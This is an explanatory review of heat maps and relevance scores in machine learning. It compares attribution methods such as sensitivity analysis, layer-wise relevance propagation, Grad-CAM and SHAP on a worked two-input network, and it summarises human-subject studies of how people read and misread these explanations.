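# Do heat maps and relevance scores help people understand a model's decisions?

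## What do heat maps and relevance scores show?

In machine learning, a heat map is a coloured overlay on an input that shows how much each part of the input counted in one decision of a trained model. Each part has a number, called a relevance score, and the strongest colours mark the pixels in a photograph or the words in a text with the highest scores. Any procedure that computes these scores is an attribution method. Research papers also call heat maps saliency maps or attribution maps.

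Most work on heat maps and relevance scores concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "volcano" or "coffee cup". These are usually neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. The first layer holds the pixel values, and the last holds one number for each class, called the class score. The class with the highest score is the network's output. Training sets the weights using labelled examples. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained the network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nobody writes down the rules such a network uses to distinguish a volcano from a hill, and they are hard to work out from the weights.

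A heat map is a local explanation, which means it explains one decision on one input rather than how the model behaves in general. It is also a post-hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an explanation in this narrow sense as the collection of features that contributed to a decision on a given example. The features must be things a person can look at or read, such as pixels or words. Montavon and colleagues aim to characterise the model's behaviour from outside, without shedding light on its inner workings.

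In a typical case from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a widely used network identified both sheep and a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The heat map for "cow" was brightest over the one black sheep, and the researchers guessed that black sheep had been scarce in the training data.

### Sensitivity analysis

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters, and it is the same for every image. A deep network has no such fixed weights because its score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels. Near a given image, however, a linear function approximates the score well. The weights of that linear function are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, which together form the gradient.

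Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient as the explanation. The relevance of input i is the size of its derivative:

Rᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ| or Rᵢ = (∂S/∂xᵢ)²

where S is the class score. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value and, since a colour pixel has three channels, keep the largest of the three. Montavon and colleagues take the square. Either way, a high score marks a pixel that needs to change only a little to move the class score a lot. The computation is cheap: one backward pass through the network, by the same procedure that training uses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method in this form, with the warning that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

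Squaring the gradient or taking its absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same on the map as one that would lower it. Montavon and colleagues also argue that, for a network that detects cars, the gradient shows what would make the image more or less a car, when the more basic question is what makes it a car.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

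*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for dividing a classifier's score among the pixels of an image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output, where the relevance is the class score, and works back to the pixels one layer at a time. At each step, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it.

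The shares follow from what happened on the way up. If unit j has the output aⱼ, and the connection from j to a unit k above it has the weight wⱼₖ, then j contributed aⱼwⱼₖ to the sum that k computed. Unit j therefore gets the same fraction of k's relevance Rₖ:

share of j from k = (aⱼwⱼₖ ÷ sum of all contributions to k) × Rₖ

A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units it feeds. Since the fractions that each unit passes down add up to one, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the class score. Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation rule to an electrical circuit, in which the current that enters at one end must come out at the others.

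Conservation alone does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues give an example of a way of splitting the score that adds up correctly but gives every input the same sign, as if no pixel ever counted against a class. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can meet. The basic algorithm, the proportional rule, produces enormous shares when the contributions to a unit nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Adding a small constant ε to the denominator prevents this but absorbs a little relevance. The units' biases, constants that many networks add to each sum, also absorb relevance, so conservation is exact only when there is neither an ε nor a bias.

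Another variant handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by two numbers, α and β, that the user picks. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one network, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one. They suggest that users who are unhappy with their heat maps try other rules and keep whichever does best on a measure of map quality. An LRP map therefore depends on the user's choices as well as on the network.

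LRP scores can be negative, which is useful when the evidence is mixed. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) trained a network to sort newsgroup posts by topic and examined a post it had correctly filed under medicine. Both methods gave high scores to "sickness", "body" and "discomfort". Only LRP gave negative scores to words such as "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which counted against medicine and pointed to the space newsgroup.

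### A two-input network worked by hand

The two methods can disagree even on a network small enough to compute on paper. Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input (1, 3), h₁ is 2 + 3 = 5. The sum inside h₂ is 1 − 3 = −2, so h₂ is 0, and the output y is 5.

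The gradient measures how y responds to small changes in the inputs. Such changes leave the second hidden unit at zero, so only h₁ affects y. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises y from 5 to 5.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 raises it to 5.1. The gradients are therefore 2 and 1, so sensitivity analysis ranks x₁ first.

LRP starts with the relevance of the output, which is 5. All of it came from h₁, so h₁ gets 5 and h₂ gets 0. Within h₁, x₁ contributed 2 × 1 = 2 and x₂ contributed 1 × 3 = 3, so x₁ gets two fifths of the 5 and x₂ gets three fifths. Their LRP scores are therefore 2 and 3, which add up to the output, as they should, and x₂ ranks first.

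Both calculations are correct. A one-unit change in x₁ changes the output twice as much as a one-unit change in x₂, because x₁'s weight in h₁ is twice as large. But x₂ is three times as big as x₁, so it contributed more to the output of 5. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output would change if an input changed, while LRP measures how much each input contributed to the output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes this as "what made the function reach a certain value and not zero". Doubling the input to (2, 6) doubles the output to 10 and the LRP scores to 4 and 6, but the gradients stay at 2 and 1.

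For ReLU networks without biases, a simpler way to compute relevance scores is to multiply each gradient by the value of its input, a rule that Montavon and colleagues derive from a Taylor expansion. In the example, this gives 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, the same scores as LRP. Under this rule, an input counts as relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it.

The same network also shows why these explanations are local. For the input (3, 1), the second hidden unit switches on, with h₁ = 7, h₂ = 2 and y = 9. The gradients are now 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under LRP, x₁ gets all 9, while x₂ gets +1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, which cancel to 0. Both methods now rank x₁ first, whereas LRP ranked x₂ first at (1, 3).

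Different methods can highlight different objects in the same photograph. Samek and colleagues discuss a picture in which yellow flowers hide part of a rooster. The evidence for "rooster" is the bird's red comb and wattle. They argue that a sensitivity map would instead highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels to reveal the hidden part of the bird would raise the "rooster" score, even though yellow flowers aren't evidence of a rooster. Samek, Müller and Montavon co-wrote the original LRP paper, so they are not neutral judges. Someone who wants to know which pixels to change has good reason to prefer a sensitivity map.

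### Other attribution methods

Several other methods appear in the experiments with people, and most are variations on the gradient or on covering things up.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works from the network's last convolutional layer rather than from the pixels. This layer consists of feature maps, grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it to get a single weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells on the networks described in the paper, which marks a soft-edged region when enlarged to the size of the photograph.

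SmoothGrad reduces the noise in gradient maps by adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing a gradient map for each copy and averaging the maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the averaged maps much clearer but slightly less precise about the exact input. The noise may come from abrupt changes in the gradient. In the two-input network, the output changes continuously as the input crosses the line x₁ = x₂, but the gradient jumps from (2, 1) to (3, 0). A large network has a vast number of such borders. *SmoothGrad* (2017), the paper that proposed the method, only conjectures that noisy gradients are the cause of noisy maps.

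Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies the result for each pixel by the difference between the pixel's values in the input and the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths also have this property. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero because its value doesn't change, even if the network's output depended on that pixel being black.

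Occlusion methods cover parts of an image and record the model's output, so they need no gradients. In the version that *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) credits to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, a grey patch covers one part of the image at a time, and the map shows the probability of the correct class for each position of the patch. RISE, which produced the map of the black sheep, repeatedly covers random parts of the image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) summarizes a pixel's RISE score as the mean prediction when that pixel is left uncovered.

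SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features to the input one by one, in every possible order, and scores each feature by the average change in the output when it is added. In practice, the software estimates this average. Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input.

Several of these can run on the two-input network at (1, 3), with zero as the baseline and as the value of a removed input:

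| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis (gradient) | 2 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 3 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 5 to 3, so occlusion scores them equally. So does SHAP, because each input adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. Depending on the method, x₁ is more important than the other input, less important or equally important. A viewer who sees only the colours cannot tell which method produced them.

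### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Because several methods disagree, researchers need a way to judge a map. They most often use faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not people understand it. Selvaraju and colleagues see a tension between faithfulness and ease of understanding, since a completely faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas behind terms such as faithfulness and found papers that use one word for different quantities and different words for the same one, so two scores for "fidelity" may not be comparable.

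As Petsiuk and colleagues explain, checking whether a heat map's bright area falls on the object a person would point to measures agreement with people, and a network may well rely on cues that people would not use. Suppose a network labels a photograph "car" because of the road. Judged against a box that somebody drew around the car, a map that correctly highlights the road would score lower than one that wrongly highlights the car.

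The deletion test leaves human judgement out. Montavon and colleagues, who call it pixel-flipping, give the procedure:

1. Record the class score for the intact input.
2. Find the feature with the highest relevance score and remove it.
3. Record the new class score, and repeat until nothing is left.
4. Plot the recorded scores and measure the area under the curve.

If the map highlights the features that the decision depended on, the score falls steeply at the start and the area under the curve is small. Samek and colleagues ran a version of this test on 5,040 photographs, overwriting patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, and the score fell much faster when they followed the LRP maps than when they followed the sensitivity maps. For text, they deleted words. Petsiuk and colleagues add the reverse procedure, the insertion test, which starts from a heavily blurred picture, restores the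 highest-scored pixels first and measures how the score rises.

Removing pixels is the weak point of these tests. A network needs a value for every pixel, so the tester has to replace the removed ones with something, and the replacement may itself affect the classification. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but it hardly works for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They therefore replace deleted pixels with a constant colour and start the insertion test from a blurred image. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blacked out pixels in steps of 10 per cent and found the same trends when they used blur and random noise instead, which is some reassurance.

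The deletion test can also give two contradictory maps the same good result. In the two-input network, the sensitivity scores rank x₁ first and the LRP scores rank x₂ first, but deleting the inputs in either order lowers the output from 5 to 3 to 0.

### The claim that anyone can read the maps

Faithfulness concerns how a heat map relates to the model. Whether people can interpret the map is a separate question, and researchers have been confident that they can. Bach and colleagues presented their heat maps as a way for a human expert to check "intuitively" whether a classification was valid. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, called explanations of single decisions an "easily interpretable"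 way to assess a classifier from a few examples, though they also described having experts inspect individual heat maps as laborious and costly.

Applied work makes the same claim more strongly. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection*, a paper on a classifier for skin lesions, says that Grad-CAM maps let users "see through the eyes" of the model. The paper concludes from the maps that its best network focuses mainly on the border of a lesion, as dermatologists do, and treats this as evidence that the network is reliable. The supporting figure shows one benign and one malignant lesion for each network.

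Deletion scores cannot support claims of this kind. *SACX*, which proposes heat maps that show why a classifier did not choose some other class, notes that its own measurements capture faithfulness but not whether people can interpret the result. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that heat maps are supposed to be easy to interpret for "both novice and expert users", to help them detect unexpected behaviour and to give them an appropriate degree of trust in the system. They looked for studies that had tested this with actual users and found very few.

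## What does a heat map leave the viewer to work out?

In *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020) argue that LRP and similar methods leave people with "a significant interpretive burden". LRP scores every pixel, but people see ears, wings and faces in a photograph, so a viewer who wants to understand a decision must first turn thousands of scores into features like these. The paper's term for these is middle-level features, meaning parts or properties of an input that a person perceives as a unit. In *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to heat maps in general. They also apply it to explanations that use pictures of a concept from outside the input, because the viewer has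 to find what in the photograph corresponds to those pictures.

Both papers assume that heat maps burden the viewer, to motivate a method that scores parts instead of pixels. How much of a burden this is in practice depends on what viewers have to infer and how well they infer it.

### The inferences behind one map

The heat map of the black sheep that a network mistook for a cow is a convenient case. To get from that map to an understanding of the mistake, a viewer has to do four things:

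1. Find the bright area. The colours fade gradually, so the viewer must decide where the area ends and whether fainter patches count.
2. Recognise what the area covers, which could be the whole animal, its head, or the animal together with some grass.
3. Decide which property of it mattered. The sheep is black, but it also has an outline, a texture and a position among the other animals.
4. Guess the rule that would carry over to other photographs. If the colour mattered, the network might take any dark animal in a field for a cow, or only a dark animal in a pale flock.

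A viewer can find the area from the map and recognise the animal from the photograph, but still has to work out which property mattered and what the rule is. When Petsiuk and colleagues guessed that black sheep had been scarce in the training data, they were assuming that the colour was responsible. That is sensible, but a network that had responded to the animal's outline could have produced the same bright patch. Someone could test the assumption by recolouring the sheep white and running the network again.

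People use heat maps to draw general conclusions about a model, so it seems fair to ask for a general rule even from a method meant to explain only one decision. The melanoma paper, for example, took its maps of single lesions as evidence that the network was reliable, which is a conclusion about lesions the network had not yet classified.

### Where the evidence lies and what it is

A relevance score belongs to a position in the input, so it can indicate where the evidence for a decision lay. But the colour, texture and shape of an ear all occupy the same pixels, and a single score cannot separate them. Müller, Thoß and colleagues suggest in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that heat maps are the wrong tool when the hard part is knowing what is in an image rather than where it is. They credit the idea to work by Thomas Fel and colleagues, and experiments on predicting a model's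 output have since tested it.

Some properties have no particular position in an image. Apicella and colleagues list shape, viewpoint and thickness among the abstract properties that people find meaningful. The camera angle in a photo of a car affects every pixel of the car, and no single spot contains it.

Overall brightness is the simplest example, because the scores are easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows day or night, and its score for "day" is the average of the n pixel values:

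S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a classifier judges a photograph by the average brightness of its n pixels. The gradient is 1/n for every pixel, so sensitivity analysis colours the whole photograph evenly, and a viewer might think that the method had failed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives pixel i the score xᵢ/n, so its map is a copy of the photograph in other colours, strongest where the photograph is brightest. If the photograph shows a beach, the viewer might think that the classifier had recognised the sun. Both sets of scores are correct, but a map can only colour individual pixels, so the viewer has to work out that the classifier uses their average.

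### Which question the map answers

A viewer also has to know what the map is meant to explain. Elisha and colleagues sort heat maps by the reference frame and the granularity of the question being asked. The reference frame can be a single class, as in "Why husky?", or a contrast, as in "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Granularity is how specific the question is, such as whether a person wants to know why the network chose "husky" or why it chose any kind of dog. Fur texture might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, in which case a map that highlights the fur would mislead a viewer who had the broader question in mind.

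The brightest part of a heat map can depend on what the map is meant to explain. Suppose a sports car's wheels add 3 to each of the scores for "sports car" and "convertible", while its fixed roof adds 2 to "sports car" and nothing to "convertible". A map for "sports car" is brightest on the wheels, but a map for the difference between the two scores is brightest on the roof, because the roof adds 2 to that difference and the wheels add 0. Elisha and colleagues used Grad-CAM and modified versions of it to make real maps of this sort for one photograph of a sports car. They asked why the network chose "sports car", why it did not choose "convertible", and why it did not choose other cars.

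Most standard methods explain a single class without naming an alternative. Elisha and colleagues think people rarely want only a single-class explanation and often have a comparison in mind. Their taxonomy identifies a way to misread a map but doesn't estimate how often viewers do so.

### How people read highlighted words

Highlighted text should be easy to interpret because people already recognise words as units, so they don't have to work out what the bright area covers. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested the more basic question of whether people perceive the scores as the colours present them.

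Researchers gave 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews, with the words shaded at random in stronger or weaker red. The crowdworkers believed that a model was judging whether each review was positive or negative, and that redder words had more influence on its judgment. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. Because the shades were unrelated to a word's length or meaning, any effect of length or meaning on the ratings must have come from the crowdworkers.

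Schuff and colleagues analysed 7,442 ratings with a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed and adjusts for people who generally rate high or low. A word's shade had by far the largest effect on its rating, so people were reading the map. Ratings also depended on several things that should not have mattered. Words of about eight letters got higher ratings than shorter or longer words in the same shade, and words in long sentences got lower ratings. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences, and they were also affected by how a word's shade compared with the other words' shades in its sentence.

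The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking program. In a further study, 60 new participants saw scores that Integrated Gradients had computed for a real sentiment model. The effects varied from study to study, but the length of the word mattered every time:

| Did it affect the ratings? | English reviews, random scores | German fact-checking, random scores | English reviews, Integrated Gradients |
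|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the shade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capital letters, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

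Part of the problem is visual, because a long word gets a larger coloured box. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar chart, in which every word has a bar of the same width, the effect of word length disappeared. They also tried making the shades paler in advance for words that people were likely to overrate. This removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither change removed most of the other effects.

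The effect of a word's meaning is more worrying, because better graphics are unlikely to fix it. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their shades justified. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7, saying it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Schuff and colleagues think people partly judge what would matter to themselves, which is easier than judging what mattered to the model. If so, people will tend to discount a map when it reveals something unexpected, such as a classifier that relies on punctuation. The evidence for an effect of meaning is weaker than for one of word length, since it appeared in only one of the two studies that looked for it.

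A word's neighbours also affect how people read its score. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied how the colour of "New" changes how important "York" looks. They used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences, and analysed answers from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. With random scores, when a moderately shaded word formed a phrase with the word to its left, people's ratings moved towards the neighbour's score. When two adjacent words did not belong together, the ratings moved away from the neighbour's score, so a pale word looked even less important beside a dark one.

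The details differed between the two groups. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right, and it could raise or lower the rating. With random scores, the result for phrases was only just significant (p = 0.038). Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a proof that such effects exist, in one setting. Their replication of the earlier work is firmer, because word length, capital letters and grammatical role affected the ratings in both groups, on new texts and with another attribution method.

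### How people read highlighted photographs

People can usually tell what a bright area covers if it fits one object well. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which 200 people each saw heat maps on 31 photographs containing at least two different objects, and chose the class that the model was focusing on. One map fitted its object closely and served as a check that people were paying attention, and 98 per cent of them chose correctly on it.

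Many maps match the object less well, and viewers' judgement of them then depends on how the designer has drawn them. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, picked Grad-CAM maps that matched an object badly. Some covered most of the object but spilled far beyond it, some covered only a small part, and some overlapped it about halfway. The 90 participants were students and online workers. A third saw heat maps, a third contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third plain masks that left only the high-scoring pixels visible. In each of 60 trials, participants saw one map drawn with nine different settings, such as a higher or lower cut-off, and ticked every version they thought captured the object.

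On average, people accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object and 2.4 when it covered too little. Some of this tolerance for oversized maps was reasonable, because a higher cut-off shrinks the area until it fits, but the instructions had asked for maps that covered the object and were largely limited to it. When maps spilled over, people accepted about four versions of the heat maps and contour lines but only 2.6 of the masks, apparently because the weaker colours let them dismiss the extra area as unimportant.

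That habit could hide a fault. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a photograph of a beagle "grass". Since the map covers the dog well enough, the viewer assumes the network chose "beagle".

Their participants judged whether a map fitted an object, not what the model did. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) has the same limit. People marked the regions of seven artworks that they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven heat maps of each artwork. This ranking measures how well the maps agree with people rather than how faithfully they reflect the model.

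Müller and colleagues had people use the highlighted areas instead of asking for their opinions. They took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but the most important 5 per cent of each. Grad-CAM and XRAI, two attribution methods applied to the same network, determined which areas stayed visible. XRAI computes Integrated Gradients and then scores whole regions of the image instead of separate pixels. For comparison, the researchers also used areas that 25 people had looked at while classifying the full photographs, and areas that the same people had outlined as relevant.

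The participants saw a class name for one second, then a fragment, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. In a first experiment with 24 people, the wrong names came from any of the other classes, which made it possible to answer by exclusion: a dark square may be hard to identify, but it is clearly not a desert. A second experiment with 24 new people therefore used only the most similar class as the wrong name, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. Guessing would have produced errors in half the trials. The actual error rates were much lower, but they depended on both the method and the type of picture:

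| Source of the visible area | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| What people outlined | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Neither attribution method was consistently easier to read. Grad-CAM often highlighted the lower part of a lighthouse and left the more distinctive top dark, but in dining rooms it tended to highlight the dishes on the table. XRAI tended to highlight areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs and computer screens, which are hard to identify in isolation and do not distinguish one room from another. Landscapes produced the most errors overall. People recognise a desert largely from properties of the whole scene, and a fragment shows little of these.

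Müller and colleagues then gave the same fragments to the network. When it was given 5 per cent of a picture of an office or dining room, the correct class was never among its top five guesses out of 365, however the fragment had been chosen. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the participants only had to accept or reject one name, and the network had not been trained on mostly black pictures. Still, it suggests that people who recognise a dining room from a few plates are drawing on what they know about dining rooms. A recognisable fragment makes it easier for viewers to name the part, but they still have to work out whether the network treated the plates as plates, as white ovals or as part of a larger pattern.

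### The reply that maps are for experts

A defender of heat maps could accept all of this and answer that a map is raw evidence for a knowledgeable reader, much like an X-ray, which is useful even though most patients can't interpret it. Bach and colleagues offered LRP as an aid to human experts, and the researchers who noticed the black sheep did get a useful hypothesis from their map. This reply implies that people who understand models and scores should read the maps correctly, so it needs to be tested on them rather than on crowdworkers and students.

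The closest test used charts of scores for tabular data. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports on data scientists who used two popular tools to examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One tool draws charts of SHAP scores. The other builds a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and is designed to be readable. The features had names such as "Age" and "Education", so the participants, unlike viewers of a heat map, did not have to identify a part from a patch of colour.

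The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company, who had a printed tutorial on the tool. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the charts. Four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong at that age. Only one noticed that three differently named job categories were the same category. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the task's six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income, was not sure why, and concluded that it "makes sense".

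In a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, about half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, which is some evidence that they were reading the content. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no more likely to voice suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across all the groups, few people could accurately describe what the charts showed, and about two thirds considered the model ready for use.

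People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately, and with less effort, than people who used SHAP. Participants' trust in the tools sometimes had little to do with the charts. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right.

These results count against the simple form of the reply, since technical training and a tutorial did not prevent serious misreadings. They may not apply to heat maps, or to readers who know the subject of the images, such as radiologists. Experience helped somewhat. Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were less inclined to accept the nonsensical charts, and one survey participant noticed the planted spike, asking "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

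## How is usefulness to people tested, and what is the overall record?

The data scientists who missed most of the planted problems still rated their understanding highly, so it isn't enough to ask people whether an explanation helped them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the available tests into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
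- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special knowledge, a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal measure, such as the area under the curve in a deletion test.

Tests that don't involve people are the cheapest. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated, or for methods that are not yet mature.

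### What participants do

In experiments with people, participants usually have one of four tasks:

| Task | What a good result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the explanation, or their trust in the model | People like the explanation or find it convincing | Whether they learned anything true about the model |
| Predict the model's output | They know something about how the model behaves | Whether they would use this knowledge while busy with a task of their own |
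| Find the model's faults | They can tell when the model relies on the wrong evidence | Whether they would find faults that no researcher had planted |
| Make their own decision with the model's help | The help improves decisions | Whether they understood the model or merely followed it |

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two ways to test it. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation, and say what the model will answer. The correct response is the model's actual answer, even if that answer is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the model's answer, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

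### When preferences and results disagree

Ratings are easy to collect, but people can prefer the explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online workers photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right three quarters of the time. The explanation was four photographs of similar plates for half of the plates, and a list of the main ingredients the system had recognised for the other half.

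In one experiment, 183 people knew the true answer and predicted what the system would decide. In another, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the system | 64% | 64% |
| Share who preferred it after predicting the system | 62% | 38% |
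| Share who preferred it after judging the plates | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own judgments about the plates preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they were less likely to follow the system's errors when shown similar plates. The prediction task did not reveal this advantage, because people predicted the system's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation. People doing that task also preferred the similar plates to the ingredient lists.

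Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict what the system will do, but they can judge a plate of food by simply accepting the system's recommendation. The researchers suspect that participants did this when an ingredient list took too much thought. In a further study, 11 people judged the plates while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

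The explanations did help overall. People were right 74 per cent of the time with them, 68 per cent with recommendations alone and 46 per cent without help. Two of these groups were very small, but repeating both experiments gave the same main results. The system was simulated and neither explanation was a heat map, so the study shows that ratings and prediction tests can mislead, but not how often they do so for heat maps. Prediction is still a sensible test for people whose job is to understand the model, such as its developers.

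### Three controls and what happens without them

Even a well-chosen task can make a useless explanation look useful. Suppose a network labels photographs "cat" or "dog", every photograph contains one of each, and the network usually names the larger animal. Participants study 20 photographs along with the network's answers, then predict its answers for 100 new ones. Guessing would get 50 right. The results below are invented, for heat maps that teach people nothing about the network:

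| Group | While studying | During the test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No maps | No maps | 70 |
| B | Placebo maps | No maps | 75 |
| C | Heat maps | No maps | 75 |
| D | Heat maps | Heat maps | 95 |

A study needs a group that sees no explanations. Researchers who tested only group C would compare its 75 correct predictions with the 50 expected from guessing, and credit the maps with the 25 extra. But group A got 70 without any maps, because people noticed from the photographs and answers that the larger animal usually won.

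A test of usefulness also needs a placebo map, which looks like a heat map but carries no information about the model. It might come from a different photograph, or mark whatever is most eye-catching. Without group B, which saw placebo maps, researchers would compare group C, which saw real heat maps, with group A, which saw none. They would find a benefit of five correct predictions, or a utility score of 1.07 (accuracy after training with explanations divided by accuracy after training without them). But group B did as well as C, so the five extra predictions came from having any coloured overlay, perhaps because people looked at the photographs for longer.

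Finally, researchers must hide the explanations during a prediction test. Group D beat group A by 25 only because the maps revealed the answers. Software computes a map for the answer the network has already given, so the map covers the cat when the answer is "cat". Participants can then tell what the network answered without knowing why. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of forward simulation allows this, since participants see the explanation while they predict.

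Hiding the explanation makes less sense when people use a model to make their own decisions, because they would also see the explanation in real use. The essential comparison is then with people who see the model's output but no explanation. Without that comparison, the benefit of the model's advice looks like a benefit of the explanation.

Placebo maps can do harm. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, describes an experiment in which people predicted a network's behavior less accurately with placebo maps, which highlighted eye-catching areas, than with no explanation. A real map could outperform such a placebo without being useful, so a sound study needs both a placebo group and a group given no explanation.

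### Müller's review of 68 studies

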